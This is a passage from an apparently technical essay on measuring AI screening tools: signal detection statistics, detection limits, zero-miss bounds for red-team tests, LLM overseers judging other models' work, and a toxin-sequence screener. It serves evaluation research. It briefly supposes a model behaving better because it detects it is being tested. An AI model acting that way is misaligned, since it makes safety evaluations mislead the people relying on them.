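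The correction hardly changes d′ at ordinary rates, but it can determine the result when a rate is 0% or 100%. In Lederman and Mahowald's best result for Qwen3-235B, the model said "yes" on 53.9% of injection trials and on none of 30 blanks, which gives a corrected d′ of about 2.2. With 3,000 blanks and still no false alarms, d′ would have been about 3.7. A d′ based on such a rate mostly reflects how many trials the tester ran, so the raw counts have to appear next to it.

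### When the two sets of scores have different spreads

Hazardous items often differ in how obvious they are. If a test set contains both blatant threats and hints that a careful reader could overlook, as it may, the scores of hazardous items will vary more than those of harmless items. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of signal detection theory that allows for this, in which the bell curves for the two groups have different standard deviations.

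Comparing two tools shows what goes wrong with the simple version. Tool A is the running example. Tool B's hazardous scores have twice the standard deviation of its harmless scores and an average of 6.28, which gives B the same area under the curve as A, 0.9975.

| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity of A | Sensitivity of B | d′ from the simple formula, A | d′ from the simple formula, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
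| 0.01% | 60% | 90% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1% | 81% | 94% | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 95% | 98% | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 5% | 99% | 99% | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Raising Tool B's threshold increases its d′ from 4.0 to 5.0, so d′ no longer separates the tool's ability from its threshold. A tester who measured both tools at a 5% false-alarm rate would find them identical and would expect B, like A, to catch 60% of hazards at a 0.01% rate, but B catches 90%. If hazardous scores vary less than harmless ones, the forecast is too optimistic instead.

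Several thresholds reveal the problem. When a tester converts both rates with *z* and plots them, equal spreads give a straight line with a slope of 1. Tool B's line has a slope of ½, the standard deviation of harmless scores divided by that of hazardous ones. A measure called *d*ₐ corrects for the difference:

*d*ₐ = √(2/(1 + *r*²)) × [*r* *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)]

Here *r* is the standard deviation of the hazardous scores divided by that of the harmless ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* prints the same formula but defines *r* as the inverse of this ratio, which would make the result depend on the threshold. For tool B, *d*ₐ is 3.97 in every row of the table, so it doesn't drift as the threshold changes. But tool A's *d*ₐ is also 3.97, so *d*ₐ, like the area under the ROC curve, doesn't show which tool is better at low false-alarm rates.

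Landy points out that when hazard scores have the wider spread, their bell curve is the higher of the two at both ends. An unusually *low* score is then also more likely to come from a hazard, so an ideal observer would flag items at both extremes. Whether a real tool should do so depends on whether its scores have that shape, and bell curves tend to fit least reliably in the tails. A hit rate counted directly at the false-alarm rate of interest requires no assumption about shape.

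### Language models that check other models' work

When a tool starts making different errors, the theory lets an experimenter test whether its sensitivity (d′) or its alarm threshold has changed. Organisations increasingly have one language model check another's output, which often comes with a procedural trace, an account of the steps the first model supposedly took. A long trace full of assurances might lower d′ by making the checking model, the overseer, worse at distinguishing outputs that contain errors from those that don't. Or it might lower the threshold, so that the overseer flags more outputs of both kinds.

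Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with five overseers and 19 tasks built from real restaurant reviews. In one task, a user asks for the best French restaurant in Nashville that meets requirements for budget, food and service. An assistant recommends either Le Sel, which meets all three, or Chateau West, which is too expensive. The overseer sees the candidates, some review excerpts and the recommendation, then accepts or rejects it. When the recommendation is wrong, one excerpt always exposes the error. In the terms used here, recommendations with an error are catch trials and correct ones are blanks.

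The experimenters used four levels of trace: none, a four-step summary, a walkthrough with a claim that every requirement was checked, and the same walkthrough with an extra claim that the requirement the error violates was re-examined. They also varied whether each excerpt carried a label naming its restaurant. They ran every combination three times and collected 4,551 usable judgments.

The overseers caught nearly everything. Across all of them the hit rate was 99.3% with no trace and 100% with the longest one, and in 98% of hits the overseer named the requirement that the recommendation really violated. False alarms rose steeply in three of the five:

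| Overseer | False alarms, unlabelled excerpts, no trace → longest trace | False alarms, labelled excerpts, no trace → longest trace |
|---|---|---|
| qwen3-next-80b | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| minimax-m2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| gemma-3-27b | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed less (from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% without labels). The rise came mostly between the summary and the first walkthrough and then levelled off, so length alone doesn't explain it. Labels helped a lot. Without them, about 60% of the reasons overseers gave for rejecting correct work were that they couldn't tell which restaurant an excerpt described. Labels removed that complaint, but false alarms in the three susceptible models still rose with the trace. In many of the remaining rejections, overseers treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one that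 the restaurant failed.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the traces moved the threshold but did not change d′. Without labels, *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58 across all overseers, while d′ stayed between 2.25 and 2.68 and accuracy dropped from 80% to 70%. The conclusion is probably right overall, but the steady d′ is weaker evidence for it than it looks. With a detailed trace, the overseers made no misses in roughly 285 trials, so the hit-rate term in d′ came from the log-linear correction. An unchanged d′ would predict about one miss at that false-alarm rate, which fits the data, but a higher d′ would fit just as well.

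The case is weaker for qwen3-next-80b on its own. With the same correction, its d′ is about 2.2 with no trace and 0.7 with the longest, where it caught all of about 57 errors but also rejected 96% of correct work. A program that rejected 96% of everything at random would catch all 57 about one time in ten, so we can't tell from these counts whether the model's d′ held steady or collapsed. The stated reasons are better evidence that the overseers, taken together, were still finding the errors. For gemma-3-27b, the same calculation gives 1.9 with no trace and 2.2 with the longest, so a shift in threshold explains that model's extra false alarms well.

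Filtering out false alarms by confidence could work for gemma-3-27b, whose average confidence was 76 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91 when it correctly accepted one. It would probably work less well for qwen3-next-80b, whose averages were 94.4 and 94.9.

Chen and colleagues also weigh the reduction in misses against the increase in false alarms. In a batch split evenly between correct and flawed work, a detailed trace lowers the miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raises the false-alarm rate from 39% to 60%, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Hazard screening rarely has an even split. If one item in a thousand were flawed, the same rates would raise that threshold to about 15,000 times. The experiment also doesn't show what a trace does when the evidence of an error is hidden or incomplete, which is the concern in screening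 for deliberate concealment.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities in 44 open models with a test called FlipAct. Each question describes a situation and a tool and asks whether using the tool is wise. For example, using a humidifier is wise in a very dry room but harmful in a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scores how much closer to normal the action would bring the situation, from −3 to +3, and "yes" is correct when the score is above zero. The slope of a model's "yes" rate along this scale corresponds to d′, and the point where the rate crosses one half corresponds to the criterion.

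The slope rose with model size within most families, and models with higher slopes also tended to have a high d′ on three of four outside tests of when to act. The criterion transferred poorly to other tests. Its correlation with the criterion on one of them, When2Call, was −0.01, so a threshold measured on one set of questions may not predict the threshold on another. The criterion also had opposite signs for two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

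Some of the models' apparent caution was a bias toward the word "no". Dong and colleagues found this by reversing the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?"), and for four of the 16 models they checked, the bias accounted for most of the measured criterion. Anyone who uses a language model as a yes-or-no screen can run the same check. Dong and colleagues also shifted the criterion by adding a pattern to a model's activations. On When2Call, this increased how often one Mistral model called a tool from 37% to 55% of cases, but lowered its accuracy by three points.

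### The limit of blank and the limit of detection

So far we have treated a hazard as either present or absent. Chemists who test blood for a drug or air for radioactivity also want to know the smallest amount they can detect, and their method for working this out works for screening tools too.

In a 1968 paper, Lloyd Currie applied eight published definitions of "detection limit" to the same simple measurement of radioactivity and got results that differed by a factor of nearly 1,000, according to NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*. He therefore distinguished three levels. The critical level is the reading above which an analyst declares that something is there. The detection limit is the true amount that will usually produce such a reading. The determination limit is the level above which the analyst can also measure the amount with a stated precision.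 A tool that only flags items does not need to make that measurement.

Clinical laboratories now calculate a threshold and a detection limit from test samples. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, explain the procedure. The analyst first measures a blank sample many times. Its readings are not all zero, because instruments are noisy, and the limit of blank is a reading that only 5% of them should exceed:

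limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × SD of blanks

The analyst then measures a sample that contains a small known amount, and calculates:

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × SD of the weak sample

A sample at the limit of detection will read above the limit of blank 95% of the time.

This is signal detection theory under other names. The limit of blank is an alarm threshold, which the analyst has set by means of blanks so that *F* is 5%. The limit of detection is the signal strength at which *H* is 95%. If both standard deviations are equal, the two averages lie 3.29 standard deviations apart, so d′ is 3.29 and *c* is zero. NIST's account gives the same 3.29 for Currie's detection limit when the analyst knows the blank well. (If each sample has to be compared with a single blank reading of its own, the noise in both readings counts and the figure is 4.65.)

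A tester does not have to accept 5% for both errors. For a false-alarm rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 95%, the distance is 2.326 + 1.645, or 3.97 standard deviations, which is the d′ of the running example. If all the hazards in that test were equally strong, they would be exactly at the tool's detection limit for those two rates.

An older shortcut uses only blanks and sets the detection limit at their mean plus two standard deviations. The laboratory would miss half of the samples whose average reading equals that limit, because half of their readings fall below it. Armbruster and Pry quote a complaint that the shortcut "defines only the ability to measure nothing". An AI developer who sets a threshold on harmless traffic without testing weak hazards is taking the same shortcut.

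They recommend 60 measurements of each kind of sample for a manufacturer establishing the limits and 20 for a laboratory checking them. The manufacturer should spread its measurements over at least two instruments and batches of chemicals, because one instrument may have unusually little noise. If more than 5% of readings from samples at the supposed limit of detection then fall below the limit of blank, the limit of detection is too low.

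The factor of 1.645 is based on a bell curve. AI scores often bunch up near 0 or 1, in which case it is safer to rank the blanks and take the threshold from the ranking. *Development of an assay of plasma neurofilament light chain* does this for a blood test. With 60 blanks, the 95% point falls halfway between the 57th and 58th lowest readings. Sixty blanks are too few for a stricter threshold, because the 99% point falls almost at the highest reading and would therefore depend on a single, possibly unusual, blank.

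### Probability-of-detection curves

Engineers who look for cracks in aircraft parts plot detection against size. The Department of Defense handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) defines the probability of detection as sensitivity for a target of a given size. When the inspection equipment returns a signal above the decision threshold, the inspector counts it as a find. The curve of detection probability against size normally climbs from near zero for tiny cracks to near one for large ones. ASTM, a standards body, notes that engineers must fix the threshold before they can draw the curve, and that the threshold corresponds to the flaw size that inspectors find half the time.

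An invented example shows how the curve follows from the two formulas above. A tool gives harmless long documents an average score of 20, with a standard deviation of 6. Each hazardous sentence raises the average by 8 points, and scores for documents with hazardous sentences have a standard deviation of 8. For each of three thresholds, the table gives the chance that the tool flags a document and the detection limit, which is the number of hazardous sentences needed for a 95% hit rate.

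| False-alarm rate | Threshold | 1 sentence | 2 sentences | 3 sentences | 4 sentences | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29.9 | 41% | 78% | 96% | 99.7% | 2.9 |
| 1% | 34.0 | 23% | 60% | 89% | 98.8% | 3.4 |
| 0.1% | 38.5 | 9% | 38% | 75% | 95% | 4.0 |

The same tool's detection limit moves from about three sentences to four as the false-alarm rate changes, so a detection limit, like a hit rate, is uninformative without a false-alarm rate. A single sensitivity figure also depends on which hazard strengths the tester chose. At a 1% false-alarm rate, sensitivity would be 99% on a test set of only four-sentence documents and 68% on an even mix of all four kinds. All the documents share the same blanks and threshold because the strength of a hazard isn't known in advance.

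A tool can miss things above its detection limit. Inspectors, for example, often quote the crack size that they find 90% of the time, with a margin for the uncertainty of a small test. They write it *a*₉₀/₉₅, meaning 95% confidence in a 90% probability of detection. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* points out that an inspection still misses about one in ten cracks of that size, so it reduces the risk from them only about tenfold.

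Plotting detection probability across flaw sizes takes many cracked specimens. NASA guidance describes a demonstration that needs fewer, in which the inspector must show a detection probability above 90% with 95% confidence at a single flaw size. The false-call rate must also stay under a cap, which is 1% in the guidance's examples, so an inspector can't pass by calling everything a crack.

### What "strength" can mean for an AI screen

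A detection limit needs a scale for measuring the target. According to the Department of Defense handbook, "size" should be explicitly defined and unambiguously measurable, so that targets with similar measurements produce similar signals, and this is especially important for shapeless targets such as corrosion damage. Most of what AI tools screen for, like corrosion and unlike a crack, has no obvious dimension to measure.

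Users care most about severity, but a tool's scores don't necessarily rise with it. A short, polite message that supplies the one missing step in making a weapon may be far more dangerous than a page of furious threats, and far harder to flag. If the most capable offenders are also the most careful writers, the detection rate could fall as severity rises, and there would be no level of severity above which the tool is reliable.

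Text length is easy to measure, so a tester can copy the chemists, who prepare weak samples by diluting strong ones. The tester places the same harmful passage in longer and longer harmless texts until the tool stops flagging it. This gives a curve of detection against length and a detection limit in words of padding, provided that the passage is still there when the tool reads the text. Leong's test program cut the passage off in 200 of 300 examples. The limit applies only to that passage, and the dilution of a hazard doesn't measure how much harm it could do.

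A human judge usually has to grade how explicit a message is, and might use a scale from 0 for a vague allusion to 3 for an open statement. These grades are ordered, but the distances between them are unknown, so a formula that adds 1.645 standard deviations would assume without evidence that the step from 0 to 1 equals the step from 2 to 3. A tester can still report the hit rate at each grade, as one could for scanners whose flags reviewers have graded by severity. The tester can also report the lowest grade that the tool flags 95% of the time, as long as the hit rate does not fall at higher grades.

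A tool may not respond to differences along even a carefully built scale. FlipAct's scale has equal steps and a fixed zero, yet Dong and colleagues found that no model reliably said "yes" more often at +3 than at +1. The models responded to whether an action helped but not to how much, and they accepted actions that left things no better about as often as helpful ones. Detection plotted against that scale is a single step, and stronger evidence does not make detection more likely.

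Using another AI model to rate the strength of each hazard can make the sensitivity curve misleading. If the rater and the tool share a blind spot, the rater will score the hazards that both overlook as weak. The curve will then suggest that the tool misses only weak hazards, and the hazards that most need attention will appear unimportant.

A single detection curve is misleading when it covers different kinds of hazard. The Department of Defense handbook illustrates this with an example in which someone pools inspection results from four engine disks. The pooled data give a reasonable-looking *a*₉₀/₉₅ of 132 thousandths of an inch, but the average curve behind that figure doesn't describe any of the four disks. The same mistake would be easy to make with Tuzhykov's service, which caught messages from perpetrators far more often than it caught reports from third parties. For a tool like that,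 a tester can choose a specific weak example of each kind of hazard, as NASA does with its single flaw size, and report how often the tool flags versions of each example, using the same false-alarm rate for all of them.

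## How far a limited number of trials bounds the miss rate

The tool in the running example missed 10 of its 200 catch trials, or 5%. On another 200 hazards of the same kind, it might have missed 7 or 14. The 5% is therefore an estimate of the tool's true miss rate, the share it would miss if the developer could test it on an endless supply of such hazards. More trials bring the estimate closer to the true rate if the trials are independent. Trials are independent when, for a tool with a given miss rate, a miss on one hazard doesn't make a miss on the next more likely.

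### Intervals around a measured rate

Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests. The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, contains the miss rates reasonably compatible with the result. For 10 misses in 200 hazards, it runs from about 2.4% to 9.0%. A tool with a true miss rate of 9.0% would miss 10 or fewer hazards in only 2.5% of tests, and a tool with a rate of 2.4% would miss 10 or more just as rarely.

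Wilson's interval relies on a bell-curve approximation. It contains every miss rate *m* that satisfies

|observed share − *m*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

where *n* is the number of catch trials. For the running example this gives 2.7% to 9.0%. The exact interval captures the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, so it is usually a little wider than it needs to be. Wilson's interval captures it about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some rates. With 10 misses in 200, either will do.

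Many textbooks teach a cruder formula, which puts the observed share under the square root in place of *m*. It gives 2.0% to 8.0% here, but it fails when the tool misses nothing, because the interval then runs from 0% to 0%. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns medical researchers that the common approximate methods do not work when a study finds no adverse events.

The false-alarm rate has an interval too. Twenty false alarms on 2,000 blanks give an exact interval of 0.6% to 1.5%, so the reviewers should expect about 610 to 1,540 false alarms on the example's 99,900 harmless items.

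### When the tool misses nothing

Suppose that a tool catches all *n* planted hazards. If its true miss rate is *m*, it catches each hazard with probability 1 − *m* and all of them with probability (1 − *m*)^*n*. The tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any miss rate that would make a perfect score less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *m*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *m* gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

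The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch and colleagues apply the rule to samples of more than 30. For smaller samples, 3/*n* is slightly too high, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne, 2022) suggests 3/(*n* + 1.7) instead.

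| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no misses | Exact upper bound | Rule of three | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 9.8% | 10.3% | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.1000% | 0.1002% | 4,742 |

Materials inspectors use the first row. An inspector who finds 29 cracks out of 29 has met the "90/95" standard for detection in NASA's single-size demonstration. (Wilson's method is too generous here. Its one-sided bound for 29 out of 29 is 8.5%, but a tool with that miss rate would get a perfect score in nearly 8% of tests.)

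The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance. Suppose an inspector passes by finding all 29 cracks in a test, but one who misses a single crack may continue to 46 and pass by missing no more. An inspector with a true miss rate of 10% would then pass 7.2% of the time, which is more than the 5% that the standard allows.

The bounds in the table are one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error is that the true miss rate is above the bound. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of that, so its upper end after no misses in *n* trials is about 3.7/*n*. For 200 trials, the one-sided bound is 1.5% and the two-sided one is 1.8%, so a reader needs to know which one a developer is quoting.

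The same arithmetic applies to blanks. A tool that raises no false alarms on 200 blanks may still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1.5%, or about 1,500 false alarms in the running example. The rate could be as high as 3% given Lindsey's 100 blanks without a false alarm, and as high as 9.5% given Lederman and Mahowald's 30.

When a hazard is very rare, even thousands of blanks may not be enough to show that a positive result is reliable. *The First Positive* (2022) discusses a diagnostic test with no false positives in 13,000 and a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the true false-positive rate is zero, every positive result is correct. If the rate is 1 in 13,000, only 4.9% of positive results are correct. If it is 3 in 13,000, the upper limit given by the rule of three, only 1.7% are correct.

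An upper bound on the miss rate can mislead people who use it as an estimate in later calculations. Suppose a tester runs 59 catch trials on each of ten kinds of hazard and the tool misses none. The bound for each kind is 5%, but the overall miss rate can't plausibly be 5%, because a tool that missed 5% of every kind would almost never catch all 590. If the ten kinds are equally common in use, the bound on the overall rate is about 0.5%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism in this way.

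*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends a Bayesian analysis, which starts from what the analyst already believes about the rate and updates that belief with the result. This makes sense for a developer's own decisions, but the bound is better to publish because outsiders who rely on the tool may not share the developer's prior beliefs.

### What a clean red-team result can prove

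In red-teaming, testers try to get an AI model to produce harmful output. Each harmful request is a catch trial for the model's safeguards, and each harmful answer is a miss. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks what a developer can conclude when the model gives no harmful answers.

Kaur's term for an unsafe model that passes such a test is "false certification". If the model gives a harmful answer to a share *p* of requests, the chance of no harmful answers to *n* independent requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To keep that chance below a limit *φ*, the developer needs

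*n* ≥ ln *φ* / ln(1 − *p*)

With *φ* at 5%, this is the zero-miss bound rearranged, so it gives the same sample sizes. AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 harmful requests. A model with a harm rate of one in a thousand would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on it. On a set of 2,100 requests, the largest of the eight that Kaur reviewed, the chance would be 12%.

Kaur argues that a clean result from these tests is strong evidence when harm is common and weak evidence when harm is rare. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence by calculating how much more likely a clean result is if the harm rate is half of *p* than if it is *p*. The table shows this calculation for 520 requests.

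| Harm rate *p* | Chance of a clean result at that rate | How many times likelier it is at half the rate | Requests needed to keep false certification below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 14 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 1.3 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 1.03 | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 1.003 | 299,572 |

The half-rate comparison is somewhat arbitrary, but the conclusion about rare harms doesn't depend on it. A model that never does harm passes the 520-request test every time, which is only 1.7 times as often as a model with a harm rate of 0.1%, so a clean result barely helps distinguish the two.

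Kaur's claim that a clean result can outweigh a single observed failure is less helpful, because both results count in the model's favour. At a harm rate of 1%, a model should give about five harmful answers to 520 requests, and at half that rate two or three. One harmful answer is fewer than expected at either rate, so it is also evidence for the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges in the body of the paper.

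For rare harms, Kaur suggests using better attacks rather than more requests. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure against a new model is as informative as a clean result on about 4,400 ordinary requests at a harm rate of 0.1%. But testers need to know both success rates, and measuring the first requires a model known to be unsafe. Few developers report testing their attacks on such a model. If the new model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested, the campaign's failure is less informative than calculated.

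### Trials that are not independent

All of these bounds assume that the trials are independent, as Kaur states. Real test sets often violate this assumption because their writers tend to produce many requests from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others.

Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within groups

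For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 requests give an estimate about as precise as 158 independent ones. Kaur cautions that this is only a rough guide to the chance of a clean result. A more careful beta-binomial calculation lets the harm rate vary from group to group. Under this calculation, a model with an average harm rate of 1% has a 12% chance of passing all 300 requests, compared with 5% if the requests were independent. If the requests in each group always succeeded or failed together, the test would amount to 30 trials and the model would pass 74% of the time.

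A developer can also miscount the trials. Kaur counts a hundred messages from an expert to a model as one trial if each message is based on the last reply. In another example, from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, testers sampled five answers to each of 328 harmful prompts, and four prompts drew at least one answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The rate per answer would better describe what users receive, but readers cannot calculate it because Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 answers scored that way.

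*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows how much dependence can change a conclusion. Kwon planted defects in eight code files and had several AI review systems examine each file three times. A system that went over the code once found the planted defect in 14 of 24 reviews, and a version that took a second look found it in 22. If the two versions were equally good, the probability of a difference at least that large would be 0.017 by Fisher's exact test, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

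Fisher's test assumes 24 independent reviews per system, but there were only eight files, each reviewed three times. If the repeats were independent and every file equally hard, about 14 of the 32 combinations of system and file should have the defect found in all three reviews or in none. Kwon observed 21 such combinations. For the single-pass system, the correlation between repeats is roughly 0.5, so its 24 reviews provide about as much information as 12 independent ones.

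Kwon therefore repeated the analysis with files as the unit. The second look gave more detections in five files, the same number in three and fewer in none. If the two versions were equally good, each of the five differences would be equally likely to go either way, and all five would point in the same direction 2 times in 32, a probability of 0.0625, which is no longer significant. The p-value for another comparison, with an outside tool, rose from 0.019 to 0.109. Even with the reviews treated as independent, neither result would have stayed significant after a standard correction for making four comparisons.

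The second look may still help. Kwon concludes that eight files were too few to tell. More repeats on the same eight files would not be enough. Kwon estimates that a new study would need 12 to 25 files, depending on how often the second look really does better.

The two-pass version missed 2 defects in 24 reviews, which gives an exact interval of 1% to 27% for the miss rate. But both misses were in the same file. If we count by file instead, the system missed a defect at least once in 1 of 8 files, which gives an interval of 0.3% to 53%. A developer who wants to know how the tool will do on new files should use the per-file interval, since repeated reviews of the same file mainly show how consistent the tool is.

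### Choosing the threshold to meet a target

A developer can also start with a target miss rate and look for a threshold that meets it, rather than fixing the threshold and estimating the miss rate. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

The developer collects *n* known hazards that played no part in building the tool and records the tool's score for each. These are the calibration hazards. The developer then picks the highest threshold for which

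(misses + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the target miss rate. With 200 calibration hazards and a target of 5%, nine misses are acceptable, because 10/201 is 4.98%. Ten are too many, because 11/201 is 5.47%. The tool in the running example would just fail, and its developer would have to lower the threshold until it caught one more hazard.

The added 1 counts the next hazard, which the tool hasn't scored yet. If that hazard comes from the same source as the 200 calibration hazards, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 201 when all 201 are ranked by score. The threshold is just below the tenth-lowest calibration score, so the tool misses the new hazard only if it ranks among the lowest ten. The probability of that is 10/201, just under the target.

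*ReCIRC* (2026) restates the conditions. The calibration hazards and the new one must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. The loss must also be monotone, which in a screening tool means that raising the threshold can add misses but never remove any. A tool that compares a score with a threshold meets this second condition. The condition may fail if the developer instead adjusts the wording of a language model's instructions, because a wording that produces fewer flags might still catch a hazard that another wording missed. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without monotonicity the error rate can exceed the target by almost any amount.

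The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, not a 95% bound on the miss rate of the tool the developer ends up with. For 200 hazards and a 5% target, about 45% of calibration sets would produce a threshold with a true miss rate above 5%, and one in twenty would produce a miss rate above 7.7%, but the developer can't tell whether their own set is one of these.

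A buyer who wants 95% confidence that this particular tool misses no more than 5% of hazards should ask for a stricter rule, which allows four misses in 200 calibration hazards instead of nine. *IntroConformal* (2026) uses this approach to filter false claims out of the answers of models that interpret images. It chooses the least strict threshold at which an upper confidence bound on the error rate is within the target. Its bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is valid for many kinds of error but very conservative when errors are rare. With that bound, a screening tool would need about 600 calibration hazards without a miss to meet a 5% target, compared with 59 for the exact bound.

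### A toxin screener tested on unfamiliar families

In *CRC-Screen*, Hasan (2026) applied conformal risk control to screening synthetic DNA orders for sequences that code for toxins. The screener combines three signals: how closely the encoded protein's sequence resembles those of known toxins, how hazardous a panel of five language models rates the protein's written description, and how closely that description resembles those of known toxins. Hasan drew 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from UniProt, a public protein database.

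The test had ten rounds. In each, Hasan set aside all the toxins from one family of animals, such as pit vipers or cone snails, and built and calibrated the screener without them. That left 51 to 58 calibration hazards, few enough that a 5% target allowed only one miss. The screener then evaluated the 5 to 29 toxins from the missing family alongside some harmless proteins. Across the ten rounds, it missed no toxins and raised one false alarm.

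Sequence similarity on its own had a false-alarm rate of 100% in every round. Conformal risk control limits the miss rate regardless of how many false alarms result, and toxins from the missing family resembled known toxins so little that it could meet its target only by setting the threshold low enough to flag everything.

Hasan left out a family to break the condition that new hazards come from the same source as the calibration hazards. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee then weakens by an amount that depends on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions. Hasan added an estimate of this distance to the 5% target to get a "certified ceiling" for each family. The ceilings ranged from 24% to 49%. The table compares four of them with the simple zero-miss bound for the same toxins.

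| Family left out | Toxins tested | Hasan's ceiling on the average miss rate | Exact 95% bound from zero misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pit vipers | 29 | 24.3% | 9.8% |
| Cone snails | 22 | 34.5% | 12.7% |
| Sea snakes | 11 | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Wolf spiders | 5 | 49.4% | 45.1% |

"Certified" is too strong for these ceilings. Hasan estimated the distance by sorting scores into 50 bins and comparing the two histograms, and concedes that the result is "not an upper bound" on the true correction. Chance also affects the estimate. The wolf spider round had only 15 test items, and 15 scores spread over 50 bins will look different from almost any other sample. This may be one reason the smaller families tend to have higher ceilings.

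The exact bound is lower than the ceiling for all ten families. It applies to the screener at the threshold it used, and it assumes that the toxins tested are a random sample from their family. "No misses in 29" is the more useful result for someone who wants to know how well the screener handles pit viper toxins.

Neither figure is good evidence about a family that nobody has tested. Across all rounds, the screener missed none of 138 toxins, which gives a bound of about 2%, but toxins from one family resemble each other, as Kwon's repeated reviews did. Counted by family, there were ten trials, and the screener could still miss something in up to 26% of families in a similar test. Hasan also used a single random split of the data and did not test orders from people who lie about what they are buying, which matters because the screener relies heavily on written descriptions.

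Hasan argues that the main obstacle to stronger guarantees is a shortage of calibration hazards. The method can't certify a target below 1/(*n* + 1), because it adds 1 to the number of missed calibration hazards even when there are none. With about 55 hazards, the lowest target is 1.8%. A target of 0.1% requires 999, and the roughly 6,000 toxins in the full database would supply about 1,800 for each round. But a larger calibration set doesn't by itself reduce the error that comes from an unfamiliar family. For pit vipers, the estimated distance between the two sets of scores accounts for 19 of the ceiling's 24 percentage points, so cutting the target from 5% to 0.1% would still leave a ceiling of about 19% unless the new toxins also made the scores more alike.

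## From the miss rate to the hazards missed in use

The miss rate is the share of hazardous items that a screening tool passes, but people who rely on the tool mostly deal with the items it passed and want to know how many of those are hazardous. In the running example, the tool passes 98,906 of 100,000 items, including 5 of the 100 hazards. Its developer could report that it misses 5% of hazards, that 0.005% of passed items are hazardous, or that it passed five hazards.

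### Three ways to state what a tool misses

These figures are the miss rate, the residual hazard rate and the number missed. With *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *p* for prevalence,

residual hazard rate = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

The table shows what happens to each figure when the same tool screens 100,000 items at different prevalences.

| Prevalence | Hazards | Miss rate | Number missed | Residual hazard rate |
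|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 5% | 0.5 on average | 1 in 198,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 5% | 5 | 1 in 19,800 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 1 in 1,960 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 1 in 179 |

When hazards are rare, the residual hazard rate makes almost any tool look good. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a vendor could truthfully advertise that 99.995% of passed items are harmless, but 99.9% would be harmless even if the tool passed everything. Comparing the residual hazard rate with the prevalence is fairer. Here the share of hazards falls from 1 in 1,000 among all items to about 1 in 20,000 among passed items, so about 5% of the original risk remains. For a tool that flags few items, this ratio is close to the miss rate.

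The number of missed hazards also depends on volume. A vendor with one small customer may say that only one hazard got through last year. If traffic in the running example grew tenfold, the tool would miss 50 hazards instead of 5, with no change in either rate. The number missed is still the most useful figure for a customer who has to prepare for the harm, if the vendor also gives the volume and the period covered.

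Catch trials can measure the miss rate. The residual hazard rate and the number of hazards missed also depend on how many real hazards there are. Nobody knows that number in live use, so testers have to estimate it.

### Scaling up from planted hazards

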